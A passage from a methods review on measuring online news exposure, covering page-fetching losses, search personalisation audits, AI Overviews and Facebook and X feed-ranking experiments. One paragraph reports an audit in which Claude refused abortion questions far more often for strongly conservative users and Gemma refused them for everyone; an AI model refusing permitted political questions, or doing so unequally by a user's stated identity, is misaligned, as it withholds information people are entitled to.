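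The researchers suggest that words on login and payment pages, such as "password" and "subscription", caused the classifier to mislabel those pages. This fits the surplus of technology articles but is hard to reconcile with the shortage of commerce articles, because words about payment should have pushed fetched pages into that category. Some of the saved pages may also have contained payment notices. If so, the participants who visited them may never have read the articles, and the saved copies correctly recorded the notices.

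### Attempts to correct the errors

Ulloa and colleagues then tried to make the topics in the fetched copies match those in the saved ones:

- They kept only the articles that the classifier had labelled with high confidence. This did not help, because the classifier was confident about some of the login pages too.
- They removed msn.com and *Der Spiegel*, the two most troublesome sites. The distributions still differed.
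- They removed the articles with no recognisable topic, which was not enough either.
- They removed those articles and everything on domestic commerce and technology. The remaining topics then matched (p = 0.599).

The last correction isn't much use in practice. The researchers knew which three categories to remove only because they had the saved pages to compare, and after removing them they could no longer study news about business or technology.

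They recommend finding a reliable way to detect paywalls, cookie notices and login pages, so that researchers can at least exclude them or report how common they are. Excluding a login page stops it from counting as a technology article, but it doesn't reveal what the participant read. Researchers might recover that by subscribing to the newspaper, but only if the participant also got past the paywall. For this reason, they also suggest discarding very short visits, which may come from people who met a paywall and left.

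### An American log fetched a year later

A US study, *Quantifying the Systematic Bias in the Accessibility and Inaccessibility of Web Scraping* (Dahlke, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), seems to show a much smaller loss. The researchers took 106,685 different page addresses on hard news and misinformation sites from the browsing logs of 1,238 adults around the 2020 presidential election. A year after collecting the logs, they opened each address in an automated Chrome browser, which could run JavaScript.

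The researchers retrieved 91.3% of the pages without restriction. Another 7.9% returned an error code, 0.7% had a paywall, a login page or a similar notice, and 0.1% crashed the browser. To find the restricted pages, the researchers trained a language model on 9,636 pages that two of them had coded by hand.

The gaps differed with the politics of the site:

| Type of site | Retrieved without restriction | Error code | Restricted page or browser crash |
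| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal hard news | 89.6% | 9.9% | 0.6% |
| Conservative hard news | 96.3% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Liberal misinformation | 98.4% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Conservative misinformation | 95.4% | 3.0% | 1.6% |

At these rates, if someone had read 100 articles from liberal news sites and 100 from conservative ones, a researcher would recover about 90 of the liberal articles and 96 of the conservative ones. That would hardly change the picture of what this person read. But the losses were much larger for some outlets. More than three-quarters of the *New York Times* addresses returned an error, and the researchers could not open any pages from the conservative misinformation site theredelephants.com.

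Dahlke and colleagues speculate that errors when fetching pages from news sites may come from publishers archiving old stories. For the *New York Times*, it seems more likely that the site blocked the requests, since it would be odd for a newspaper to take down most of its election coverage within a year. The error codes include "forbidden" as well as "not found".

Misinformation was easier to recover than hard news overall (95.9% against 91.1%). The GESIS experiment found a similar pattern in Germany, where hyperpartisan sites lost less than newspapers. Because the two studies used different methods in different countries, the pattern is probably not specific to either one.

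### Why one study found a much larger loss

The main reason is that the GESIS researchers had the page that the user saw, while Dahlke and colleagues had only the address. Dahlke and colleagues counted a page as retrieved if it loaded and the language model found no sign of a restriction. If the Daily Post had cut the rent cap article to a two-line summary by the following year, the summary would count as retrieved in the American study, but its distance from P417's saved copy would be close to 1.

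If P417 had instead hit a paywall that the Daily Post later removed, the researchers would retrieve an article that she never read and count that as a success too. Ulloa and colleagues criticise the American study for assuming that restrictions did not affect the participants themselves.

The lack of a saved copy also explains why the American study found so little change over time. Its first fetch came a year after the visits, so it could measure only the changes after that. By the third fetch, a year after the first, the restricted share of hard news had risen from 0.7% to 2.9%. In the GESIS experiment, most of the loss appeared immediately, and most of the rest came within a month.

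Other differences between the studies make it impossible to say how much of the gap is due to the missing originals. Dahlke and colleagues used a real browser and counted each address once, however many people had visited it. They also left out msn.com, either because people mostly visited its homepage or sports pages or because its political label seemed wrong. In the GESIS data, the same portal supplied nearly a third of the visits and did badly. Running the American team's browser on the German addresses would help separate these explanations.

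The 91.3% is a share of addresses and the 33.8% is an average difference between texts, so a researcher can't subtract one from the other to find a true loss.

### Where the missing quarter comes from

Adam and colleagues take their figure of a quarter of pages lost from *The sources and correlates of exposure to vaccine-related (mis)information online*, a study by Guess, Nyhan and colleagues of what Americans read about vaccines online.

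That study had browsing records from 7,320 people, from periods between October 2016 and early 2019. The researchers tried to download the text of every page the participants had visited, and succeeded for 74% of the different addresses. They then searched that text for words about vaccines, which left 3,508 addresses. The missing 26% is a share of all the different addresses people had visited, and nobody knows how many of the lost pages mentioned vaccines.

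Guess and colleagues thought the failures were probably either expired links or "query results that we could not access". Fetching sooner would have helped mainly with the expired links. They did not report how many pages were of each kind.

The figure is good evidence that many pages go missing when researchers fetch an entire browsing history, but it is a poor guide to news articles, for which the American election study found far fewer failures. It also doesn't show whether the 74% matched what participants had seen, because the study that produced it also had no saved copies.

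Pew Research Center (2024) found a similar figure for webpages in general, whether or not anyone in a tracking study had opened them. A quarter of all webpages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 were no longer accessible by October 2023. Older pages were more likely to be gone, with 38% of pages from 2013 inaccessible, compared with 8% of those from 2023.

### Fetching pages in 2026

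The GESIS experiment took place as websites were beginning to restrict the companies that collect text for training AI models. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) tracks robots.txt files, in which site owners list the automated visitors they don't want. The share of sites that disallow OpenAI's crawler has grown since the company announced the crawler in summer 2023, and reached 25.2% among the thousand most visited sites.

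A robots.txt file is only a request, and these entries name AI companies, not university researchers. Active blocking is a bigger obstacle. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) reports a test of 10,000 websites with four browser set-ups. Depending on the set-up, 7 to 15% of the sites soft-blocked the automated browser, meaning that they responded but withheld their normal content. Bot-detection software caused 82% of these blocks.

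Whether a site blocked the browser depended on which company delivered its pages, not on how popular the site was. Researchers therefore can't fix the problem by sampling popular and obscure sites separately. The same paper surveyed published measurement studies and found that 83% did not report how often sites blocked them.

It is less clear whether blocking still affects reputable news sites more than misinformation sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) tested how news sites responded to two signatures of the AI company Anthropic. 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites appeared to block Anthropic-AI. For ClaudeBot, the shares were 24.8% and 25.6%. If sites treat researchers' programs the same way, the bias in a fetched collection could depend on which signature the researchers use, as it did with *Der Spiegel*.

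Both the German and the American researchers suggest looking for missing pages in online archives, but this has also become harder. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* (Lozo, 2026) reports that 241 sites, including 23 news organisations, blocked the largest public archive of webpages. By June, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the archive's access, according to Nieman Lab figures in Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). The Internet Archive estimates that it has preserved roughly 15% of pages that have otherwise vanished.

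An archived page can preserve an article that the publisher has deleted. But it is also a copy that somebody else's computer fetched, so it is less likely to contain an article that only subscribers could read.

### What neither experiment measured

Both studies were limited to fairly stable pages. Dahlke and colleagues left out homepages, as the GESIS researchers did, and also deleted everything after the question mark in each address. Google was not on their list of sites, but if it had been, P417's search for the Civic Union would have been shortened to `google.com/search`. They write that their method "does not consider personalized content" and that future work should capture it in real time.

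The experiments apply to only one of the three pages P417 opened that evening, the article. A server can't fetch her Facebook feed without her login.

A participant's search page is harder to study this way. The researchers' server would also get a list of results, but any difference between its list and hers would combine the effects of the server's location, the time between the two requests, random variation, and anything Google knew about her.

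Levenshtein distance would also be a bad way to compare the lists. If a hostile story about the Civic Union's finances replaced a friendly one at the top, and the other nine results stayed the same, only about a tenth of the text would change, even though P417 would see a very different first result.

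## What recorded result pages show about search engines

Robertson and colleagues did not have to fetch anyone's search results afterwards. Their extension saved the first page of Google results whenever a participant searched, so they knew what Google had displayed as well as what people had clicked on. The published version of the study covers about 328,000 result pages, from 275 people around the 2018 US elections and 418 around those of 2020, according to Stening's *New research pushes back against charge* (2023), an article from the researchers' university. (The figures below come from the 2022 preprint, which counts 459 people in the second wave.)

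### Links shown, links followed and sites visited

The researchers compared three sets of news links for each participant: those Google showed, those the participant followed from Google, and all those in the participant's browser history. They scored each news site by who had shared its links on Twitter, from −1 if only registered Democrats had shared them to 1 if only registered Republicans had.

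They scored each result page by giving more weight to the sites near the top. They took the first site's score, the average of the first two, the average of the first three and so on, and then averaged all of these. Suppose a page lists three sites with scores of 0.6, 0 and −0.6. The running averages are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so the page scores 0.3. If the same sites appear in reverse order, the page scores −0.3, although a plain average would be 0 in both cases.

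The partisan gap in the table is the difference between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat. The last two columns give the share of the average participant's news links that led to unreliable sites, which the researchers identified from two existing lists.

| | Partisan gap, 2018 | Partisan gap, 2020 | Unreliable, 2018 | Unreliable, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
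| Shown by Google | 0.062 | 0.037 | 2.05% | 0.72% |
| Followed from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 | 2.36% | 2.03% |
| All browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 | 3.03% | 1.86% |

The partisan gap was smallest in what Google showed people and largest in their overall browsing. None of the gaps is large on a scale from −1 to 1. A gap of 0.206 is about the distance between Salon and Jacobin, both left-leaning, and a gap of 0.037 is only slightly more than the distance between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*.

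Unreliable news was rare on every measure. At least one unreliable site appeared in the results of 2.46% of the average participant's searches in 2018 and 1.18% in 2020. The 2020 figure for links followed, 2.03%, is uncertain because participants followed only 195 links to unreliable sites during that wave, and about 7% of participants accounted for 90% of those.

In both waves, strong Republicans visited more unreliable news than independents did. But Google did not show them significantly more of it once the researchers accounted for demographics and search queries.

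### What a list of visits would have suggested

In 2020, the saved Google result pages contained 586,803 links to news sites, and participants followed 13,088 of them. For each link they followed, there were about 44 others that an address log would miss. Participants probably never scrolled down to some of these. Still, about half of their searches returned at least one news site, so they came across news on Google far more often than a record of their visits would show.

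A researcher with only the visits would also have lacked the first row of the table. She would have found that strong Republicans and strong Democrats went from Google to differently slanted sites, with a gap of 0.106 in 2018, and she could easily have blamed Google's ranking. The saved pages show that the gap was only 0.062 before anyone clicked. So roughly 40% of the gap in 2018, and 60% in 2020, arose from which results people chose. (These shares are approximate, because the researchers gave extra weight to top results only when scoring what Google showed.)

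The two groups also typed different searches, so Google's software isn't necessarily responsible for the rest. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning results than independents, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for search wording. With the same control, strong Republicans still followed more right-leaning links than independents did, by 0.09 points in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats did not differ significantly from independents in the links they followed.

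Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' own choices drive their exposure to partisan and unreliable news on Google Search more than Google's curation does. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said in Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* that this "doesn't let platforms like Google off the hook". Some participants saw highly partisan or unreliable sites in their results, and earlier experiments suggest that even a little such exposure can do harm.

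Visits alone can provide some evidence about filter bubbles. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and calculated how much the positions of each news site's visitors varied. The average variance was 2.92 for visits that didn't involve Google and 3.59 for visits through Google, so the visitors who came through Google were more politically mixed. This is evidence against the idea that Google sends each side to its own outlets. But it doesn't show whether Google offered people a mixture of sites or people picked the less familiar ones from a list that suited their politics.

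### Saved pages, scored by site

Robertson and colleagues saved the full code of each result page, but for these findings they used only the links, shortened to their domains. The domains were enough to separate what Google showed from what people chose, without classifying the content.

They acknowledge that this hides any differences within a site, where Braghieri and colleagues found most of the variation in slant. The small partisan gap in the results is therefore a gap between sites, and the gap between articles could be larger.

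Google also prints a snippet under each link, a line or two that it usually takes from the linked page. In *Auditing the Partisanship of Google*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2019) ran politically slanted searches and used a list of partisan words to score both the snippets and the linked pages. The snippets were generally more partisan than the pages, for both left-leaning and right-leaning searches. People who read the results without clicking see only the headlines and snippets, and a site's score measures neither. Researchers can go back and score the snippets only if they saved the result pages as well as the links.

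### The same search in two windows

Real searches make it hard to separate personalisation from people's choice of words. To control for this, Robertson and colleagues described each participant's searches with nine scores, based on which words tended to occur together, and added the scores to their statistical models. The control is rough because the scores are averages over everything a person searched for, so two people with similar averages may have typed quite different things about the election.

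A better test is to run the same search at the same moment in a comparison browser. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, did this with 187 people in the United States in January and February 2017, around Donald Trump's inauguration. The test worked as follows:

1. Each participant answered a survey and installed a Chrome extension, which opened a normal window and an incognito window.
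2. The extension ran 21 political searches, such as "Donald Trump" and "republican", in both windows at once. The normal window had the participant's cookies, logins and search history, while the incognito window did not use the cookies.
3. It also ran the searches that Google's autocomplete suggested for each of the 21, which brought the total to 105 per person.
4. It saved both result pages every time, and the researchers compared the two lists of links.

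This produced 15,337 pairs of pages. To compare them, the researchers used rank-biased overlap (RBO), which measures how much two lists have in common in their first result, their first two, their first three and so on, and gives the early comparisons more weight:

personalisation = 1 − RBO

A score of 0 means the lists are identical, and 1 means they share no results. With the weights used here, swapping the first two results would add about 0.06 to the score, while swapping the ninth and tenth would add about 0.004. The weights roughly match how often people click on each position.

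Robertson, Lazer and Wilson describe the personalisation they found as relatively low. Personalisation was 19.3% higher for people logged in to Google than for people who were not, and 37.6% higher on 20 January than four weeks later. It varied with people's opinion of Trump, and was highest among those only mildly for or against him, but it did not differ between Democrats, Republicans and others (p = 0.87).

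The tests treated all 15,337 pairs as independent observations, although each person contributed about 80 of them. The differences by login and by opinion of Trump are therefore less certain than they look. The lack of a difference by party is more convincing, because even an overly sensitive test did not detect one.

However, the score measures how much two lists differ, not in which direction. If Google had moved stories that favoured their party up the page equally often for Democrats and Republicans, both groups would have had the same score despite seeing opposite results. The study of the 2018 and 2020 elections used scores that do show direction, and it found only a small gap between what Google showed the two groups. Together, the studies make a strong partisan filter bubble on Google unlikely for desktop users in those years.

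The comparison window also had flaws. As in Juneja and colleagues' YouTube test, it counted random variation as personalisation and missed tailoring by location. The researchers had to trust that incognito mode stopped Google from recognising the participant.

*Google, How Should I Vote?* (2024) reports that a 2013 audit by Hannak and colleagues attributed differences in 11.7% of results to personalisation. At that rate, about one of P417's ten results for "civic union" would reflect something Google knew about her. The same review cites Trielli and Diakopoulos, who found that Google tended to return similar results even when the wording of the searches reflected different ideologies. If so, partisans who phrase their searches differently still see many of the same links, which may partly explain why the gap in exposure was so small.

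### When the page contains an answer

All of these studies date from when a Google result page was mostly a list of links. In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, which are summaries that a language model writes and Google usually places above the links. If P417 now searches for "should rents be capped", she may read a paragraph of arguments and close the browser, and her address log will contain her search but not the arguments she read.

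The best-known study of how people use these summaries, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), relied on logged web addresses rather than recordings of users' screens. In March 2025, 900 American adults let an app log the addresses they visited, including those of 68,879 different Google searches. A commercial scraping service reran all of these searches between 7 and 17 April, and Pew treated the resulting pages as the ones participants had seen. This is outside scraping, with a delay of between one and nearly seven weeks.

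An AI summary appeared in 18% of the searches. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They also ended their browsing session more often after a page with a summary (26%) than after a page without one (16%).

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data further in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The differences remained after they controlled for the length and form of the search and for each person's habits, but they do not claim that the summaries caused the differences.

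### How far to trust a repeated search

Pew says that a summary may change over time and that its results describe the pages as they were when the service collected them. Whether this matters depends on the result.

If a search produced a summary in March but not in April, or the reverse, Pew put the visit in the wrong group. Such errors usually make two groups look more alike, so the real difference in clicks may be larger than Pew found.

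Pew's click rates are more doubtful. Pew counted a click on a result only if the next address in the person's log matched a link on the page the service had fetched. If P417 had clicked on a story that had dropped out of the results by April, Pew would have recorded that she left Google for a different site. Such errors would make clicks look rarer than they were, both on pages with summaries and on pages without them.

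The wording and sources of an AI summary are harder still to recover. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran the same searches twice and found that AI Overviews were less consistent between the two runs than ordinary results. A long delay can also change whether an AI answer appears at all. According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), AI answers appeared for 1% of searches about Covid in 2024 and 66% in 2025. A researcher who repeated somebody's 2024 Covid searches a year later would mostly have got AI answers that the person never saw.

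### AI summaries recorded in users' browsers

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recorded Google result pages as 1,065 Americans used them, for two weeks each in January and February 2026. Their Chrome extension logged the links and their positions, every click and scroll, and whether and where an AI Overview appeared.

For a randomly chosen group, the extension also removed each overview and moved the other results up. In both this group and the control group, over 95% of people noticed nothing or weren't sure. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference in clicks between them is good evidence of the overviews' effect.

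In searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people for whom the extension hid it. In searches that triggered no overview, the two groups hardly differed (0.63 and 0.66), as expected. The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. The trade publication PPC Land reports that a revised version of the paper from June 2026 gives the loss of clicks as 39.8%, up from 38%.

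Overviews appeared in about 42% of searches, and 72% of the searches with an overview led to no click on an outside site. So in about 30% of searches, the participant had an AI-written answer on the screen and opened no other website from the page. A researcher with only the addresses would see no sign in those cases that the participant had read anything.

In this experiment, people clicked through to an outside site at least once in 28% of searches with a visible overview, compared with only about 9% in Pew's data. Pew's reliance on repeated searches may explain some of the difference. The samples also differed, and Pew looked only at the next address a person visited, while Agarwal and Sen counted every click from the page.

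How often people see an AI Overview depends on what they search for. The rate was lowest in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of trending searches that a crawler sent to Google:

| Study | Searches | Who loaded the page | Share with an AI Overview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | 68,879 by a US panel, March 2025 | A scraping service, in April | 18% |
| Grossman and colleagues | 5,000 from a public set of real queries, December 2025 | A scraping service | 51.5% |
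| Agarwal and Sen | 70,132 by US Chrome users, early 2026 | Participants' own browsers | About 42% |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | 55,393 trending searches, spring 2026 | A crawler | 13.7% |

Searches phrased as questions are much more likely to produce an overview than searches for a name or a couple of keywords. In the spring 2026 crawl, 64.7% of questions produced one, compared with 9.5% of other searches. P417's two-word search for "civic union" might well have returned only links, while a question about the party's rent policy would probably have produced an overview.

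### Political answers without a source to look up

Grossman and colleagues got an AI Overview for 93.8% of their political searches. Across the sensitive topics they tested, 33.4% of the overviews expressed a stance.

A source list doesn't help with AI overviews, because the only site in the log is `google.com`. The slant of the websites an overview cites may differ from what the person read, because the overview may use them selectively and people hardly ever open them. To find out whether P417 read an argument for or against the rent cap, a researcher would need to capture the text of the overview she saw and classify it. Captured pages and site labels were enough for Robertson and colleagues to study ordinary search results, but studying AI answers also requires classifying the captured text.

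Agarwal and Sen studied clicks without examining politics, and Pew did not analyse the political slant of the summaries it collected. Tools for analysing that slant exist. *SearchLog* (Spina and Trippas, 2026) presents an extension that saves result pages together with any AI summary, though they built it for laboratory sessions rather than months of ordinary browsing.

People also take political questions to chatbots. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that most of these conversations are practical, such as asking what a policy means or getting help with an official letter or a long document. Requests for information, writing help and document work made up 89.5% of users' political messages. A log of web addresses would reveal even less about such a conversation than about a Google search, because a chatbot's address doesn't normally include the question.

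Asking the chatbot the same question again may not reproduce the original answer either, because the reply can depend on what the user has said about themselves. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested this with scripted users who stated different political identities. Anthropic's Claude answered questions about abortion 35% of the time for strongly conservative users and 5% of the time or less for everyone else, while Google's Gemma refused to answer these questions for any user.

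The audit concludes that researchers can measure this kind of unequal treatment only by randomly varying the user's identity. Saved conversations would show how often real people encounter it, but they have the same weakness as saved result pages, because people ask different questions. If P417 told a chatbot how she votes and it then declined to discuss abortion, her saved conversation would contain the refusal. To learn whether the refusal depended on her vote, a researcher would have to ask the chatbot the same question while posing as a supporter of another party.

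## What recorded feeds show about social media

Researchers can check whether Google personalised a results page by running the same search in a second window, but a Facebook feed has no search term to repeat, and nobody outside the company can see which posts the software left out. The largest study of political news in feeds avoided this problem by using Facebook's own records.

### Posts available, shown and clicked

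González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, analysed data on 208 million American users around the 2020 election. The study came from a partnership between academics and researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner. As Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the data covered about 640,000 political news stories from 35,000 domains. For each story, the researchers compared three groups of users:

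- the potential audience, who could have seen the story in their feeds
- the exposed audience, who saw a post containing it
- the engaged audience, who clicked on the post, reacted to it, reshared it or commented on it

If the exposed audience differs politically from the potential audience, Facebook's ranking is a likely cause. A difference between the exposed and engaged audiences comes from users' choices. A browser extension could have recorded the 40 posts P417 saw and anything she clicked on, but not the hundreds of other posts Facebook could have shown her.

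To measure how far liberals and conservatives saw different news, the researchers used a segregation index:

segregation = average conservative share of the audience for the news that conservatives saw − average conservative share of the audience for the news that liberals saw

The index is 0 if everyone sees the same news, and 1 if conservatives and liberals see no news in common. When the researchers calculated it by domain, the exposed audience scored about 0.35, so the news that conservatives saw had an audience 35 percentage points more conservative than the news that liberals saw.

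González-Bailón and colleagues report that segregation was high and that it increased from the potential audience to the exposed audience, and again from the exposed audience to the engaged audience. The first increase would mean that Facebook's ranking separated the two sides.

### How pooling stories changes the index

Suppose the Daily Post publishes two articles. The first reaches 90 conservatives and 10 liberals, and the second reaches 10 conservatives and 90 liberals.

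Of the 100 conservative readers, 90 read an article with a 90% conservative audience and 10 read one with a 10% conservative audience, so the average audience was 82% conservative. For the liberal readers, the average was 18%. The index calculated by article is therefore 0.82 − 0.18, or 0.64.

If the researcher pools the two articles, the newspaper has 100 conservative readers and 100 liberal ones. Every reader has read a source with a 50% conservative audience, so the index is 0. Splitting a site's audience into audiences for individual stories can raise the index but can't lower it.

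If pooling lowered the index by the same amount at every stage, a researcher could still use domains to find out whether ranking raises segregation. But the amount depends on which sites are in the mix. Suppose that two videos on one video site have the same audiences as the two Daily Post articles, and that two partisan newspapers each publish one article, again with those audiences. Then Facebook's ranking removes both videos:

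| | Index by story | Index by domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before ranking: two videos and two articles | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| After ranking: two articles | 0.64 | 0.64 |

By domain, segregation doubles. By story, nothing has changed, because the videos divided people as sharply as the articles did.

### Messing's objection and the reply

In a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, argued that something like this had happened in the Facebook study. He pointed out that segregation rose between the potential and exposed audiences when González-Bailón and colleagues analysed domains. When they analysed the addresses of individual stories, segregation was higher at both stages but did not differ meaningfully between them.

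Messing preferred the analysis by story, with some support from the study itself. According to the study, a focus on domains probably understates segregation. In a longer post, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing suggests that links to mixed sites such as YouTube and Reddit may have ranked poorly on Facebook. Perhaps the software treated more of them as misinformation or spam, or favoured Facebook's own videos because they loaded faster. These are guesses, but any of them would produce the pattern in the table.

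Messing worked at Facebook until January 2020 and co-wrote a 2015 study that found individual choices mattered more than ranking. The argument here rests on the other side's published results, so this background doesn't affect it.

Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer answered in the same issue of the journal. They made three main points about the data:

- Ranking did increase segregation by story for links shared by users and by pages. For links shared in groups, it caused a large reduction.
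- Among people with a strong interest in politics, segregation by story was higher after ranking for most of the period.
- Audiences became more polarised after ranking whether the researchers counted domains or stories. In particular, the cluster of news with an almost entirely conservative audience grew.

The first point is the most useful because it explains how the overall figure could stay flat while ranking had an effect. The reply doesn't show that segregation by story rose for Facebook news as a whole, so the study's general claim about ranking holds only when segregation is measured by domain. In the letter, Messing calls the increases for users and pages "traces", while González-Bailón and Lazer consider them substantial.

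### What a story's address still leaves out

Green et al. and Braghieri et al. found that site labels hide differences between stories. In the Facebook dispute, the choice between analysing domains and analysing stories also changes the conclusion about the effect of ranking. A researcher with only domain data would conclude that ranking pushed liberals and conservatives further apart, and would have no way to see the error.

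However, the segregation index measures who saw a story, not its content. The study also covered only posts that linked to political news, which made up 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook during those months. If the two political posts from P417's gardening group were neighbours' complaints about the council, without a link, the study would have excluded them. To include such posts, researchers would have to classify their text.

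*Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) compares how often people shared stories with how often people saw them, using another Meta dataset of 130,448 widely circulated links from 2017 to 2022. Stories with more shares generally got more views, but the relationship was weaker for stories with intensely partisan audiences. At the same number of shares, sources with higher credibility scores got more views. This is evidence against the idea that Facebook simply favoured partisan news. But views per share also depend on how many friends or followers the sharers have, so ranking may not be the only cause.

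All these results also come from particular versions of Facebook. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) studies later changes. González-Bailón and Lazer note that Facebook has also started adding posts to feeds purely because its software recommends them. Almost anyone could be shown such a post, which makes it harder to say what a user's feed would have contained without ranking.

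### Why a saved feed needs a comparison

Suppose five of the six political posts in P417's saved feed favoured the Civic Union. The feed doesn't show whether her friends, pages and groups wrote more of these posts or the software prioritised them.

If they had published 60 political posts that day, 50 of them friendly, then picking six at random would give five friendly ones on average. Ranking would have made no difference to the balance. If only 30 of the 60 had been friendly, a random six would contain three on average, and the extra two might be the software's doing. (They might also be luck, so a researcher would need feeds from many people.)

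Facebook's records included the pool of posts available for the feed. Researchers who use a browser extension usually don't have that pool, so they need another way to estimate what the feed would have looked like under a different ranking rule.

### Randomly assigned subscriptions

For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2020), Levy recruited American Facebook users in February and March 2018 and randomly offered them subscriptions to up to four liberal outlets, up to four conservative outlets, or none. The liberal outlets included MSNBC and the *New York Times*, and the conservative ones included Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*. Participants subscribed by liking an outlet's Facebook page, which allowed its posts to appear in their feeds.

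Of the 37,494 people who completed the first survey, 1,835 kept a Chrome extension for at least two weeks. It recorded the posts they saw as they scrolled, as well as their visits to news sites. People saw far fewer posts from the outlets on offer when those outlets were on the opposing side. Levy separated the possible reasons with a simple formula:

posts seen from an outlet = subscriptions × the outlet's share of the feed, once subscribed × total posts seen

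In an invented example, people offered outlets from their own side subscribe to two on average. Each outlet fills 1% of their feed, so 20 of the 1,000 posts they see come from those outlets. People offered outlets from the opposing side subscribe to 1.6 on average. Each outlet fills 0.5% of their feed, so 7.6 of the 950 posts they see come from those outlets.

Levy's method calculates the algorithm's part in the gap of 12.4 posts by keeping the second group's subscriptions and total posts but giving its outlets the first group's 1% share. The second group would then see 15.2 posts instead of 7.6, so the algorithm accounts for 7.6 of the missing posts. By the same method, fewer subscriptions account for 1.9 and less Facebook use for 0.4. The remaining 2.5 come from the factors acting together.

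The algorithm was the largest factor in the experiment too. Even when people had agreed to subscribe to an outlet from the other side, Facebook showed them fewer of its posts than it did for outlets on their own side. People were also less likely to accept outlets from the other side in the first place, with 48% accepting at least one, compared with 59% for outlets on their own side. They may have used Facebook less afterwards, but that result was significant only at the 10% level.

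Levy doesn't conclude that Facebook sorted posts by their politics. The software responds to what people click on, so some of the effect calculated for the algorithm is a response to users' own behaviour. The algorithm's effect grew slightly over time, which fits this explanation. Levy also looked for signs that Facebook showed conservatives the more conservative posts from an outlet and liberals the more liberal ones, and found none. Labelling outlets instead of posts therefore probably distorted this experiment's results very little.

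In the control group, the posts in people's feeds were no more favourable to their own side than the outlets they had already subscribed to. A researcher with only those feeds and subscription lists, and no experiment, would have wrongly concluded that ranking had no effect.

Levy suggests that people who subscribe to opposing outlets without being prompted are unusually interested in them. They click on the outlets' posts, so Facebook keeps showing them those posts. The random offers also reached people who would not otherwise have subscribed, and the algorithm filtered more of these posts out of their feeds.

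After about two months, people who had received offers from opposing outlets scored slightly lower (0.03 standard deviations) on affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the other party compared with one's own, than people who had received offers from like-minded outlets. The offers did not measurably change opinions on political issues.

### Two feeds from the same account

On X, a researcher can get a feed for comparison without changing which accounts anyone follows. In 2023, users could choose between a "For you" feed, with posts selected and ordered by X's algorithm, and a "Following" feed, which listed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first.

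Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid participants to run a Chrome extension that saved the first 100 posts from each. There were 784 people who ran it before the experiment and 599 who did so at the end. The researchers then used software to classify the posts by political leaning and type of account. The two feeds differed as follows:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
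| --- | --- | --- |
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |

X's algorithmic feed showed users nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, but the political posts in their chronological feeds were also mostly liberal. After the researchers adjusted for differences between users, the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by about 20% and the share of liberal posts by about 3%. Someone who had saved only the algorithmic feed might have concluded that X favoured liberals.

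A log of visited addresses could not have provided the data in either column. A list of news sites would also have been insufficient, because the algorithm more than halved the share of posts from news outlets while adding posts from activists.

The main experiment tested whether these differences affected people's politics. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active American X users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

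Switching the other way had no measurable effect on political views. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation.

### Why a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect went only one way because the algorithm changes whom people follow, and people keep following those accounts after they switch it off. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. When the researchers then looked at these people's chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

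The explanation is plausible but uncertain. Only 1,206 of the participants had started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

The chronological feed may already contain some of the algorithm's past effects. In that case, comparing it with the algorithmic feed understates the algorithm's influence. The same applies to the pool of posts in the Facebook study, because Facebook recommends friends, pages and groups whose posts then count as available to the user.

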